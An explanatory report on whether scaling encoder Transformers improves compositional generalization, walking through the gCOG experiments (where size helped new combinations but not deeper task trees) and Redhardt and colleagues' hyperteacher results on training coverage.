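# Does scaling Transformers improve compositional generalization? Why size may help systematicity but not productivity

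## Systematicity, productivity and what it means to scale an encoder Transformer

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned in other combinations. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat" without being taught it. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether neural networks have this ability, and as networks have grown, the debate has come to include whether larger size produces it. This report is about Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and mainly about encoder Transformers, which read the whole input at once and answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

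A toy task makes the terms concrete. A three-by-three board holds one red counter and any number of blue ones. The command "rotate" turns the board a quarter turn clockwise. The command "shift" moves every counter one column to the right, and a counter that leaves the right-hand edge comes back on the left. Given a board and some commands, the model has to name the square where the red counter ends up. It is trained on the two single commands and on the pairs "rotate rotate", "shift shift" and "rotate shift", but not on "shift rotate". The order of the commands matters. A red counter in the top-left corner returns there after "rotate shift", but "shift rotate" sends it to the middle of the right-hand column.

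Testing the model on "shift rotate" measures systematicity, which is whether it correctly handles new combinations of known parts in structures of a size seen in training. Testing it on "rotate shift rotate" measures productivity, which is whether it correctly handles structures longer or deeper than any seen in training.

### Where the two ideas come from

Both ideas figured in a debate about the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought could not have the structure of a neural network. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book might understand only one of these, because each entry stands alone. To Fodor and Pylyshyn, the obvious explanation was that speakers build sentences, and thoughts, out of the same reusable parts.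 Nothing in the networks of the time guaranteed this, so a network could understand one sentence but not the other.

The argument from productivity starts from a stronger premise, that people can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences and must do so by finite means. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to leave this argument aside, since an opponent could deny that a finite brain has an unbounded capacity. They nonetheless concluded that networks cannot have the expandable memory that productivity needs, because adding units to a network produces a different network, whereas adding tape to a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) leaves its program unchanged. This argument concerns what kind of system a network is, so experiments are still needed to find out whether a large network that has mastered pairs of commands will get three in a row right.

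Researchers still disagree about how systematic neural networks can be. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the usual replies, that networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed and people less systematic, and calls the remaining gap "smaller than ever before". In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained specifically to compose, and found that it struggled with rules only slightly outside its training data.

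Some of the disagreement comes from testing different things under one name. *What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) contrasts studies in which Transformers fail compositional tasks with others in which they succeed. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) separates two kinds of failure in networks like Lake and Baroni's that a single overall score would have combined. The failures on longer sequences concern productivity, which Lake and Baroni explicitly set aside, while the failures of composition concern systematicity, which they claimed their networks showed.

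The separate tests in common use owe much to *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), which turned the philosophical notions into five tests. Besides systematicity and productivity, it tested whether a model treats synonyms alike (substitutivity), whether it works out the inner parts of an expression before the outer ones (localism), and whether it applies a general rule even to exceptions (overgeneralisation). For systematicity, the training data left out every sequence containing any of four pairs of string-editing functions, such as "swap" applied to the result of "repeat", but included each function in other combinations. For productivity, the model trained on shorter sequences and was tested on longer ones. The Transformer lost accuracy on both tests, and lost more on productivity.

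These tests measure only behavior. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn located compositionality in the representations themselves. A model that answers "shift rotate" correctly passes the test whether or not its representations are compositional.

A longer input does not always require more operations. Raunak, Kumar and Metze (2019) argue in *On Compositionality in Neural Machine Translation* that handling a long input is a different problem from applying known rules without limit. They joined pairs of sentences that a translation network had already handled individually, and its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 30.19 to 27.50, although the network had no new rule to apply. On the toy board, extra squares would lengthen the input without adding operations, while a third command would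 add one token and one operation. The productivity tests that matter most for scaling add operations, and they measure difficulty by task depth, the number of levels in the tree that describes a task. Studies count levels differently, so a depth of 3 in one may not match a depth of 3 in another.

### From input to answer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for translation, with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one symbol at a time. An encoder Transformer has only the encoder. Its input might be, for example, a board and the commands "shift rotate".

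The input is a row of tokens, the units that the model reads. The twelve tokens here are a blank one used only to collect the answer, the nine squares, and the two commands. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. The length of this vector is the model's width, which Vaswani and colleagues set to 512.

The positional encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. Without it, "shift rotate" and "rotate shift" would be the same unordered set of tokens, and the model could not answer them differently. An absolute encoding represents a token's position in the sequence, while a relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens. With absolute encoding, the third command of "rotate shift rotate" is at position 13, which no training input reached.

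Then the first layer begins, with attention. From each token's vector the model computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices it has learned. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and gives that token the weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. In this way the vector for "shift" can incorporate the location of the red counter. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

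Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. The model multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After each of these two steps, the model adds the step's output to the vector that went in and rescales the sum.

That is one layer. Each later layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, and the original encoder had six layers. Each layer normally has its own weights, but a recurrent-depth (or looped) Transformer applies the same layer or block repeatedly.

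The model's last step is a classification. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual method, in which the model projects the final vector of the special answer token onto the possible labels. For the board, there are nine labels, one per square, and the most probable label is the answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), relying on this one vector discards useful information in other tokens and earlier layers.

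### Why the number of steps is fixed

Within a layer the model processes all tokens at the same time, but each layer needs the previous layer's output. The longest chain of sequential computations therefore depends on the number of layers, and it is the same length for "rotate" as for a sequence of thirty commands. A recurrent network reads token by token, so it takes more steps when the input is longer. Vaswani and colleagues count n sequential operations for a recurrent layer on n tokens and a constant number for an attention layer. They wanted this property because it lets many processors share the work of training.

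*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) argues that any network that runs this much in parallel probably faces similar limits on what it can compute. In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey the theory and describe two main ways around the limit. The number of layers can grow with the input, or the model can write out intermediate results and read them back. A step-by-step model does the second, because it is trained to write out intermediate results as well as answers, while a direct model is trained only on final answers. An encoder Transformer of the kind described here is always direct because it has nowhere to write intermediate results.

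A Transformer doesn't necessarily use one layer per command. A two-layer model could shift in the first layer and rotate in the second, leaving no layer for a third command. But it might instead merge two commands into a single operation before applying it to the board, or store a table of answers for each pair. Extra layers don't guarantee success. An eight-layer model trained only on pairs may have room for a third operation but not have learned to use it, because its training never required one. Much of the disagreement over scale is about whether networks fail on deeper tasks because they cannot compute them or because they never learned to.

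### What "larger" can mean

Model scale is the size of the network, which can be increased in several ways. The original Transformer encoder has a width of 512 and a feed-forward inner width of 2,048. Each layer has roughly 3.1 million parameters: about one million in the four 512 by 512 attention matrices and about two million in the feed-forward step. Doubling the number of layers doubles the parameter count, while doubling both the width and the inner width roughly quadruples it.

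Adding attention heads at a fixed width, by contrast, adds no weights in the original Transformer and almost none in variants that also split the width among the heads. It only divides the attention more finely. In the original design, each of eight heads works with 64 numbers, where a single head would work with all 512, and eight 512-by-64 matrices hold as many weights as one 512-by-512 matrix.

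| What grows | Parameters | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, from 6 to 12 | double | double |
| Width, from 512 to 1,024 | about four times | unchanged |
| Heads, from 8 to 16 at fixed width | unchanged | unchanged |
| Training examples | unchanged | unchanged |
| Different combinations in training | unchanged | unchanged |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide. Quadrupling an encoder's layers or doubling its width gives about the same number of parameters, but the deeper network has four times as many sequential steps as the wider one.

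The training data can vary in the number of examples, which is the data scale, and in the number of command pairs those examples cover. The red counter can stand on any of nine squares, and each of the other eight squares either has a blue counter or is empty, which makes 2,304 boards. With five training commands (two single, three pairs), the researcher can collect up to 11,520 different examples. However many of them the model sees, they cover only three of the four pairs. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, a 2025 paper on image models, reports accuracy drops of 27 to 95% on unseen combinations in basic settings, and finds that adding more examples of familiar combinations is not enough to eliminate these drops.

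Ten commands can form 100 pairs and 1,000 chains of three, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with chain length. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) therefore defines a model as generalizing compositionally if it can learn the whole family of tasks from a training set that grows more slowly than exponentially as tasks gain components.

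Both the number and the choice of combinations the model sees in training matter. Coverage is how fully the training set includes each part in the positions and pairings that the test uses. Without "shift shift", no pair in the toy training set would start with "shift", but the test pair "shift rotate" does.

### Reading a test score

An in-distribution test uses items drawn like the training items, such as a fresh board with "rotate shift". Out-of-distribution items differ from the training items in a planned way. Both "shift rotate" and "rotate shift rotate" are out-of-distribution, so readers can't tell from that label alone whether a study measured systematicity or productivity. The score on the in-distribution test should be read first, because a model that fails that test has not learned the task, and its other failures mean little.

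Most studies use exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if all of it is right. Hupkes and colleagues apply it to whole output sequences, where it gets stricter as the sequence gets longer. A model that gets each symbol right 99% of the time, independently, produces a perfect sequence of 20 symbols about 82% of the time and one of 50 symbols about 61% of the time. Some of the drop in accuracy on longer outputs can therefore come from the measure alone. Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *On the generalization capacity of neural networks during generic multimodal reasoning* by using questions with one-label answers.

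Accuracy also has to be compared with chance, which on the board is one in nine, or 11%. Ito and colleagues compute chance from how often each answer occurs in the training set, because some of their 138 possible outputs are far more common than others. If all the outputs were equally common, chance would be below 1%. In one of their tests it is 33.10%, so a model that scored 40% there would have learned very little.

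A score below chance can be informative too. A model that ignored order and treated "shift rotate" as "rotate shift" would score 0% on the toy test, because the two orders never leave the red counter on the same square. A model can also get some chains right without applying the operations. "Shift shift shift" puts every counter back where it started, so a model that did nothing would get it right. This is an example of composition equivalence, where two different sequences of operations give the same output for the same input.

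### The question

When Ito and colleagues enlarged an encoder Transformer, it got better at new combinations but no better at deeper tasks. There are three possible explanations for the difference. The coverage explanation, which draws on Redhardt and colleagues, is that scale is enough as long as the training tasks cover the space of tasks, so failure on deeper tasks points to a gap in the training set. The computation explanation is that deeper tasks need more sequential steps, which extra parameters supply only if they add layers. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that, for a simplified class of Transformers, adding a layer makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable. The position-and-training explanation is that the failure comes from choices such as the positional encoding. It rests on work by Csordás and colleagues and by Ontañón and colleagues,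 in which relative encodings improved productivity.

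## The gCOG experiments, where size helped new combinations but not deeper tasks

Ito and colleagues at IBM Research studied which features of a network's design help it with unfamiliar tasks. They trained small networks from scratch instead of adapting a large pretrained one, because it is hard to know which combinations were in a pretrained model's training data. Their benchmark, gCOG (Generic COG), adapts COG, a 2018 question-answering dataset.

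Each item has an instruction and a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares hold an object, which is a letter in one of ten colors. The network takes the instruction and grid as input and picks one answer from a fixed list of 138: True, False, the ten colors, the 26 letters (which the paper calls shapes) and the 100 squares.

The instructions use eight operators. Exist checks whether an object, such as an orange "t", is on the grid. GetLocation returns an object's square. GetColor takes a letter and returns its color, while GetShape takes a color and returns the letter. The other four, SumEven, SumOdd, ProductEven and ProductOdd, check whether the sum or product of an object's coordinates is even or odd. If the red "c" is at (4, 6), SumEven returns True, since 4 + 6 = 10. The program that generates the items ensures that each question has one right answer, so it never puts two green objects on the grid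 when the question is about the letter of the green one.

gCOG joins these questions into larger ones with if-then-else statements. In an example from Ito and colleagues, if there is a pink "t" on the grid, the network has to report the location of the blue "z". Otherwise, it has to report the letter of the green object.

The network receives its input as tokens, not as a picture and an English sentence. Each square is one token that encodes a color and a letter, and each operator in the instruction is another token. Ito and colleagues reasoned that a network that can't generalize with inputs this simple is unlikely to do so with pixels and prose. Token inputs also mean that a wrong answer can't come from misreading a picture.

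### Counting the tasks

The smallest task combines one operator, one letter and one color, so there are 8 × 26 × 10 = 2,080 of these. Adding one conditional raises the number to 5,624,320,000. The condition has to return True or False, which rules out GetColor, GetShape and GetLocation. That leaves five operators and 5 × 26 × 10 = 1,300 possible conditions. Any of the 2,080 single tasks can fill either branch, so the total is 1,300 × 2,080 × 2,080.

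These counts overstate the variety somewhat. GetColor uses only the letter and GetShape only the color, so there are 6 × 260 + 26 + 10 = 1,596 different single questions, and about 3.3 billion with one conditional. Some of the conditional tasks are the same task in another form. For example, "if the sum for the red b is even, do A, otherwise do B" always gives the same answer as "if the sum for the red b is odd, do B, otherwise do A", a case of composition equivalence.

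Still, no network in the study could have seen more than a small fraction of the possibilities. The longest training run used 59.98 million items, which would cover less than 2% of even the smaller figure if every item contained a different conditional. Nesting a second conditional inside one branch of the first raises the count to roughly 30 quadrillion (2 × 1,300 × 2,080 × 5.6 billion).

### What a deeper task requires

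Ito and colleagues count the if-then-else as its own level of task depth. A single operator has depth 1. A task with one conditional has depth 3, with the condition at the top, the if-then-else below it, and the two branch questions at the bottom. Each further nested conditional adds two levels, so the depths in the study are 1, 3, 5 and 7.

Answering a deep question takes fewer operations than you would expect from these numbers. According to the project's code page, *Generic COG (gCOG)*, the if-then-else sends the network down the left branch if it receives True and the right branch if it receives False. An operator's output therefore only selects which question comes next and is never an input to the next operator.

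One example of a depth-5 instruction starts by checking whether a pink "t" exists. If it does, the next step is to check whether the coordinates of the red "b" add up to an even number. The answer is the color of the "o" if they do and the letter of the green object if they don't. If there is no pink "t", the answer is the location of the blue "z". The instruction has five operators, but the answer depends on only three of them when there is a pink "t" (Exist, SumEven and one of the two Get operators in that branch) and only two when there isn't.

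The example trees that Ito and colleagues draw appear to grow this way, with one conditional nested at a time. The following counts are for trees of that shape.

| Task depth | Conditionals | Operators in the instruction | Operators needed for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 2 to 4 |

A tree with conditionals in both branches at every level would have more operators, 15 at depth 7, but no path through it would use more than four. So the shallowest productivity test adds at most one operator to the path compared with the deepest training tasks.

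The network doesn't have to work through the tree in order, either. All the operators read the same unchanged grid, so a network could in principle evaluate them all at once and then use the results to pick the final question. On the toy board with "rotate" and "shift", by contrast, the second command acts on the board that the first one left behind. gCOG is thus a fairly easy test of whether a network can carry out a long chain of operations, which makes failure on it more surprising.

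In *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) later proposed a stricter way to measure difficulty. They represent an arithmetic problem as a circuit, whose depth is the longest path from an input to the output and whose size is the number of connections. They expect depth to relate to the number of layers a Transformer needs, and size to how much it has to process in parallel, so they recommend varying the two separately. gCOG's productivity test varies them together because a deeper tree is also a longer instruction, so a failure at depth 5 could come from the nesting or just from the length.

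### The six base networks

Before changing the size of anything, Ito and colleagues compared six small networks. Two were recurrent, a plain recurrent network and a GRU (a variant with gates that control what it remembers). The other four used attention:

- The single-stream Transformer puts the instruction and the grid into one sequence and processes them together. It is the plain encoder Transformer of the group, and its base version had one layer, one attention head and a width of 256, with an extra feed-forward network on top.
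- The dual-stream Transformer processes the instruction and the grid separately and combines them only at the end.
- The cross-attention model also starts with separate streams, but then computes queries from the instruction and keys and values from the grid, so the instruction determines which squares the model draws on.
- The Perceiver-like model, based on an existing design called the Perceiver, has its own set of 256 internal units, which query first the instruction and then the grid.

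Within each test, all six trained on the same number of items, between 48 and 60 million depending on the test.

### More objects on the grid

The first test changed only the number of distractors, the objects on the grid that are irrelevant to the question. The networks trained on single operators with one to five distractors, and Ito and colleagues then tested them with 10, 20, 30 and 40. All six networks did well on new grids with one to five distractors. With more, only the cross-attention and Perceiver-like models still performed excellently. The GRU and the single-stream and dual-stream Transformers generalized somewhat to 10 distractors but did much worse at 20.

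This test adds input without adding operations, much like joining two sentences in Raunak and colleagues' translation experiment. A network can therefore fail it without having failed to combine anything.

To find out why cross-attention helped, Ito and colleagues looked inside the networks. They took 800 items with 40 to 50 distractors and measured how similar each pair of grids was. They then measured how similar the same pairs were in each network's second-to-last layer, and compared the two tables of similarities. The comparison used the distance

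A = ‖XQ* − Y‖

where X is the network's table, Y is the table for the grids, and Q* is the rotation or reflection that brings X as close to Y as possible. A smaller distance means that the layer retains more information about the grid. They corrected for each network's starting point by subtracting the distance before training. The cross-attention and Perceiver-like models ended up closest to the grids, and the recurrent networks furthest away. With six networks that differ in many ways, this is suggestive at most, but it fits the idea that the weaker networks had lost track of the objects before they reached the answer.

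### New combinations

Ito and colleagues tested systematicity in two ways. In the simpler test, the networks trained on certain objects with some operators and were tested on the same objects with other operators. For example, a network might train on "does a blue 'a' exist?" and "get the location of the red 'b'", then be tested on "does a red 'b' exist?"

All six networks got more than 78% of these new pairs right, and the two models with cross-attention got more than 97%. Chance was 33.10%, a figure that a short calculation reproduces. Suppose a network knows which kind of answer each operator calls for, but guesses within that kind. It gets a true-or-false question right half the time, a color one time in ten, a letter one time in 26 and a square one time in 100. With all eight operators equally common, its average is

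(5 × 1/2 + 1/10 + 1/26 + 1/100) / 8 ≈ 0.331

So 33.10% is already the score of a network that has learned something about the task, and 78% is well above it.

The harder test used conditionals. The networks trained on a subset of the trees of depth 1 and 3, and were then tested on depth-3 trees that combined the same operators in new ways. All six networks exceeded 98% accuracy on their training items. The best, the Perceiver-like model, scored only 75.4% on fresh items of the kind used in training and 65.7% on new combinations. The second-best scores were 59.2% on the fresh items, from the cross-attention model, and 54.1% on new combinations, from the plain recurrent network. The one-layer encoder Transformer therefore scored at most 54.1% on new combinations.

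The gap between 98% and 75% suggests that the networks partly memorized their training items. Ito and colleagues also report that the training loss jumped whenever the training set was redrawn, as would be expected if the networks had memorized some of the old items. The Perceiver-like model dropped at least 22 points from training items to fresh items from familiar combinations, but only about 10 more on new combinations, so most of its trouble at depth 3 was with learning the task itself.

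Scores well above chance at depth 3 don't show that a network uses the condition at all. If the condition holds half the time, a network that ignores it and always answers the "then" question correctly scores about 60%. It is right whenever the condition holds and in about a fifth of the other cases, where the two branches happen to have the same answer, mostly because two true-or-false questions often agree. The cross-attention model's 59.2% and the recurrent network's 54.1% are no better than that, and the Perceiver-like model's 65.7% is only a little better.

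### Deeper trees

For the productivity test, Ito and colleagues trained the six networks on trees of depth 1 and 3 and tested them on depths 5 and 7. All six learned their training sets but scored at or below chance at both test depths.

If chance means the same here as before, the networks did worse than a shortcut that ignores the conditions. A depth-5 tree has three or four final questions, so a network that picked one at random and answered it correctly would score roughly 40 to 47%, including the times when it picked the wrong question but the answers happened to match. A score below 33.1% suggests that a network often gave the wrong kind of answer, such as a color when the right answer was a square.

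The paper also reports that networks trained only on depth 1 did poorly on depths 3, 5 and 7. This is weak evidence about productivity, because a network can't learn what an if-then-else does from a training set without conditionals. In their later paper, Ito and colleagues require that every way of combining parts in the test also occur in training. Training on depths 1 and 3 meets this requirement, so that version is the relevant test of productivity.

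The gCOG base models used absolute positional encodings. Ito and colleagues repeated the test on deeper trees with relative encodings, which had improved productivity for Csordás and colleagues and Ontañón and colleagues, but all the models failed again, with similar results. They failed even though the instructions ended with an explicit end marker, which Csordás and colleagues had found useful. On new combinations at depth 3, the results were broadly similar with both encodings, although the cross-attention models did somewhat worse with relative ones. Ito and colleagues suggest that new combinations only require swapping parts within a familiar structure, while deeper trees require building an unfamiliar one.

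### Making the encoder larger

The base encoder had a single layer, so its poor results might have been due only to its small size. Ito and colleagues therefore trained a second set of single-stream encoders with 1, 2, 3 or 4 layers and 1, 4 or 8 attention heads per layer, for twelve combinations. The largest has the same number of layers and heads as BERT-small, a compact version of Google's BERT encoder, but a width of 256 instead of 512.

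These encoders differ from the base model in more than size. They have only a linear layer on top, without the extra feed-forward network, to turn the encoder's output into scores for the 138 answers. They use relative positional encoding throughout, and they trained on 11.98 million items, between a fifth and a quarter of what the base networks received. Comparing the base encoder with the four-layer encoder therefore mixes several changes, and only comparisons among the twelve encoders isolate the effect of layers and heads.

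Ito and colleagues chart their results and describe the direction of the effects. They average over head counts to show the effect of layers, and over layer counts to show the effect of heads.

| Test | 1 to 4 layers | 1 to 8 heads |
|---|---|---|
| More distractors | better | slightly better |
| New operator-object pairs | better | slightly better |
| New combinations at depth 3 | better | slightly better |
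| Depths 5 and 7 | no improvement | no improvement |

The gCOG researchers describe the largest encoder's results on distractors and new combinations as excellent, but no increase in size made a difference on the deeper task trees.

Heads helped less than layers, as one would expect, since at a fixed width only extra layers add weights and processing steps. With a single layer, an instruction token can pick out the matching object on the grid, but other tokens need a second layer's attention step to use what it found. Extra layers and cross-attention may have improved results on the same tests because both make it easier for the network to match the instruction with the grid before it answers.

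The sweep also shows that a plain encoder is not inherently bad at new combinations. The base version probably did poorly in large part because it had only one layer. In the abstract on the conference website, Ito and colleagues list standard Transformers among the designs that did poorly and credit only cross-attention with the gains. In the published paper's abstract, they also credit deeper attention layers.

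At depth 3, extra layers also raised accuracy on new items of familiar kinds, many of which the base networks had been failing. Some of the gain on new combinations must therefore have come from learning the basic task better, and this part is hard to separate from better recombination. The gain is still real, since a network that hasn't learned what a conditional does has no chance with a new one, but it is a weaker finding than a larger network becoming specifically better at recombining what it has learned.

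The one-layer networks in the base experiments hadn't properly learned depth 3, which could explain why they failed at depth 5. The failures on depths 5 and 7 in the sweep are harder to explain this way, because the largest encoder did very well on new depth-3 trees and still failed at depth 5, where the path has at most one more operator.

### What the sweep left untested

The range of sizes is small. The four layers of the largest encoder have about a million attention weights in total (4 layers × 4 matrices × 256 × 256), the same number as one layer of the original Transformer encoder. Most encoders in practical use are several times larger, and a result from one to four layers may not carry over to twelve. However, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) later reported similar trends on a different task for a model with 12 layers and 12 heads and one with 3 layers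 and 6 heads, which suggests that the result might carry over.

Ito and colleagues kept the width at 256, so models with more weights also had more layers. We therefore can't tell whether the improvement on new combinations came from the extra weights or the extra steps. Varying the width as well would have separated the two effects.

The flat result on deeper trees is a little more informative. The three operators and two conditionals at depth 5 might need more than one layer. If a lack of sequential steps were the only obstacle, going from one layer to four should have helped at least somewhat, but it didn't help at all. Either four layers were still too few, or the encoders had never learned a procedure that extends to a second conditional. The first explanation seems unlikely because a network can evaluate so much of a gCOG question in parallel.

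All twelve encoders also trained on the same amount of data, 11.98 million items, and the study didn't test any of them with more or less. The base networks trained on about five times as many items for the productivity test and still failed, but the encoder among them had only one layer. The largest encoder, with four layers, was never trained on the larger set of 60 million items. This hardly matters for new combinations, because the larger encoders succeeded with the smaller amount. The extra data might have helped with deeper trees, though nothing in the results suggests that it would.

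Perhaps the most serious limit is that training covered only two depths, 1 and 3. Depth-1 instructions contain no conditional and depth-3 instructions contain exactly one, so the networks never trained on a conditional inside another. They could learn to treat whatever follows an if-then-else as a final question, which is correct for every training item but wrong for every depth-5 tree whose answer lies beyond the second conditional. Adding depth 5 to the training set and testing on depth 7 would have shown whether the networks could learn that conditionals nest and apply this to an unseen depth.

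## The view that scale is enough when training covers the combinations

The gCOG encoders may have failed on deeper trees because of what they trained on. The best evidence that training data can be the deciding factor comes from Redhardt and colleagues. They found that a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers without attention, handled unseen combinations well once it was large enough and had trained on enough different tasks. They were testing the common view that a network needs compositional structure built into its design because there will always be more combinations than the training data can cover. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. By October they had changed "leads" to "can lead", which fits their results better because scaling worked only for some choices of training tasks.

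### Tasks built from shared modules

The experiments use what Redhardt and colleagues call a compositional task family. Each task combines up to K of M modules, each with a weight, and one fixed rule turns the chosen modules and weights into a function from inputs to outputs. Different choices must give different functions, so that every component matters. The length of the shortest program for the rule must also grow more slowly than exponentially with K. If every combination had its own unrelated answer, the program would have to list them all, and no learner could work out an unseen combination from the others.

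Even modest families have too many combinations for training to cover them all. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 modules and 906,192 ways to choose six of 32, not counting the different weights.

The main family is the hyperteacher, which Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*. The hyperteacher is a small network that produces the right answers, and a second network, the student, learns to imitate it. Each module is a 16-by-16 matrix of random numbers that never changes. For each task, the hyperteacher goes through four steps:

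1. It picks up to K modules and gives each a weight between 0.5 and 1.0.
2. It multiplies each chosen matrix by its weight and adds the results into a single matrix.
3. It multiplies an input of 16 random numbers by this matrix and sets negative results to zero.
4. It multiplies what is left by a last matrix, Ω, which is the same for every task, and gets 16 output numbers.

As a formula:

y = Ω ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M) x)

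Here x is the input, Θₘ is the matrix of module m, and zₘ is the module's weight (zero if the task doesn't use the module). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The formula leaves out a constant that each module adds.

Because of the ReLU, the student can't learn each module's answer and add the answers up. Suppose module A multiplies the input by (1, −1) and module B multiplies it by (0, 1). If the input is (0.2, 0.6), module A alone gives −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0, and module B alone gives 0.6, so the separate answers add up to 0.6. Together the modules multiply the input by (1, 0), so the right answer is 0.2.

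The order of the modules doesn't matter in the hyperteacher, however, because it adds them together. "A and B" is the same task as "B and A", whereas "shift rotate" and "rotate shift" are different tasks on the toy board.

### How well the networks handled unseen tasks

In most experiments the student had four hidden layers of 1,024 units. It predicted y from the input x and a description of the task. Redhardt and colleagues withheld between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks in families with 8, 16 or 32 modules, trained the student on the rest, and tested it on the withheld ones. They drew fresh inputs throughout, so the training data was limited only in the variety of tasks.

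They measured success with R², which is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. R² on unseen tasks rose as they added modules or components, or withheld a smaller share of the tasks. The number of training tasks the student needed to reach an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

The slower growth is what their definition of compositional generalization calls for. But that definition concerns growth in the number of components, K, and they plotted the requirement only for K = 4, 5 and 6, adding modules at each value. Three values are few for judging whether a curve is exponential.

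Redhardt and colleagues also varied the number of hidden layers (two or four) and the width. Given enough data, larger networks consistently did better on unseen tasks, even though they have more room to memorize their training tasks.

The result also held for six ways of describing the task. The identity description gives the student the weights themselves, and the orthogonal one mixes them with a fixed matrix. The language description is a sentence such as "Use module A and module B". Two others scramble the weights without losing information, one with a neural network and one by cutting the range of values into intervals and rearranging them. The few-shot description gives the student only some inputs with their outputs, without naming the modules. The table gives the scores for 16 modules and three components.

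| Task description | R² on unseen tasks | Linear decoding from the description (R²) | Linear decoding from the third layer (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Orthogonal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Neural-network scramble | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Interval shuffle | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Few-shot | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.90 |

The last two columns show how well a simple linear model could recover the task's modules and weights. With the few-shot description, the linear model did worse than guessing when given the description itself, but scored 0.90 when given the activations of the student's third layer. By that layer, the student had computed which modules were in use.

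Networks generalized better when the linear model could decode the modules better, across different amounts of data, network sizes and task descriptions. The identity description gives the modules directly in the input, yet in the networks that failed on unseen tasks, the linear model could no longer recover them from the deeper layers. A complete description of the task is therefore not enough for generalization. Redhardt and colleagues found a looser version of the same link in four image generators, which they asked for pictures like a panda with melon eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. These results are correlational, so they can't tell us whether a readable representation causes the success or only accompanies it.

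They repeated the experiments on a second family of tasks, in which an agent moves around a grid and collects objects according to a mix of color preferences. The trends were the same, but accuracy on unseen mixes was lower, at 82% to 92% across five kinds of description.

Redhardt and colleagues tested a Transformer only in the appendix. It had four layers, four heads and a width of 256, the same shape as one of the gCOG encoders. Like that encoder, it answers directly, without intermediate steps, but each token can use only the tokens before it. It improved with more training tasks, as the multilayer perceptron did, but needed fewer tasks. They never varied its size, so their finding that larger networks do better is based only on multilayer perceptrons.

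The hyperteacher is more similar to a Transformer than it looks. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that multi-head attention can be rewritten as a network that produces the weights of another network, which is also how the hyperteacher works.

### Why memorizing should lose

A network can do well in training by storing a separate answer for each task, or by learning the modules and the rule that combines them. The central argument for scale is that, as the number of tasks grows, the capacity needed to store the answers grows much faster than the capacity needed to learn the modules and the rule.

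Redhardt and colleagues proved that the general solution stays small. For any number of modules M and any error ε, there is a multilayer perceptron that matches the hyperteacher to within ε on every input in a bounded range, and the number of neurons it needs grows like 1/√ε + M. Their proof constructs the network. It first computes the entries of the combined matrix, which are just weighted sums. It then has to multiply each entry by an input number, which a ReLU network can't do directly. But since

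ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

it only needs squares, and it can approximate a square with short straight segments. Fifty segments are enough to keep the error below 0.0001 between 0 and 1. The rest is adding up, setting negatives to zero and applying Ω.

Going from 16 to 32 modules therefore at most doubles the part of the network that depends on M, while the number of possible sets of six modules rises from 8,008 to 906,192.

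I think this argument is good but proves less than it seems to. A network can do well in training by memorizing only the tasks it trains on, not the whole family. If it trains on 1% of those 906,192 sets, it has about 9,000 answers to store, and it may well have room for them. The argument does explain why more training tasks help, because each one adds to what a network would have to memorize without making the general solution any larger. But it doesn't explain why larger networks helped, since they have room to memorize more. For that, Redhardt and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

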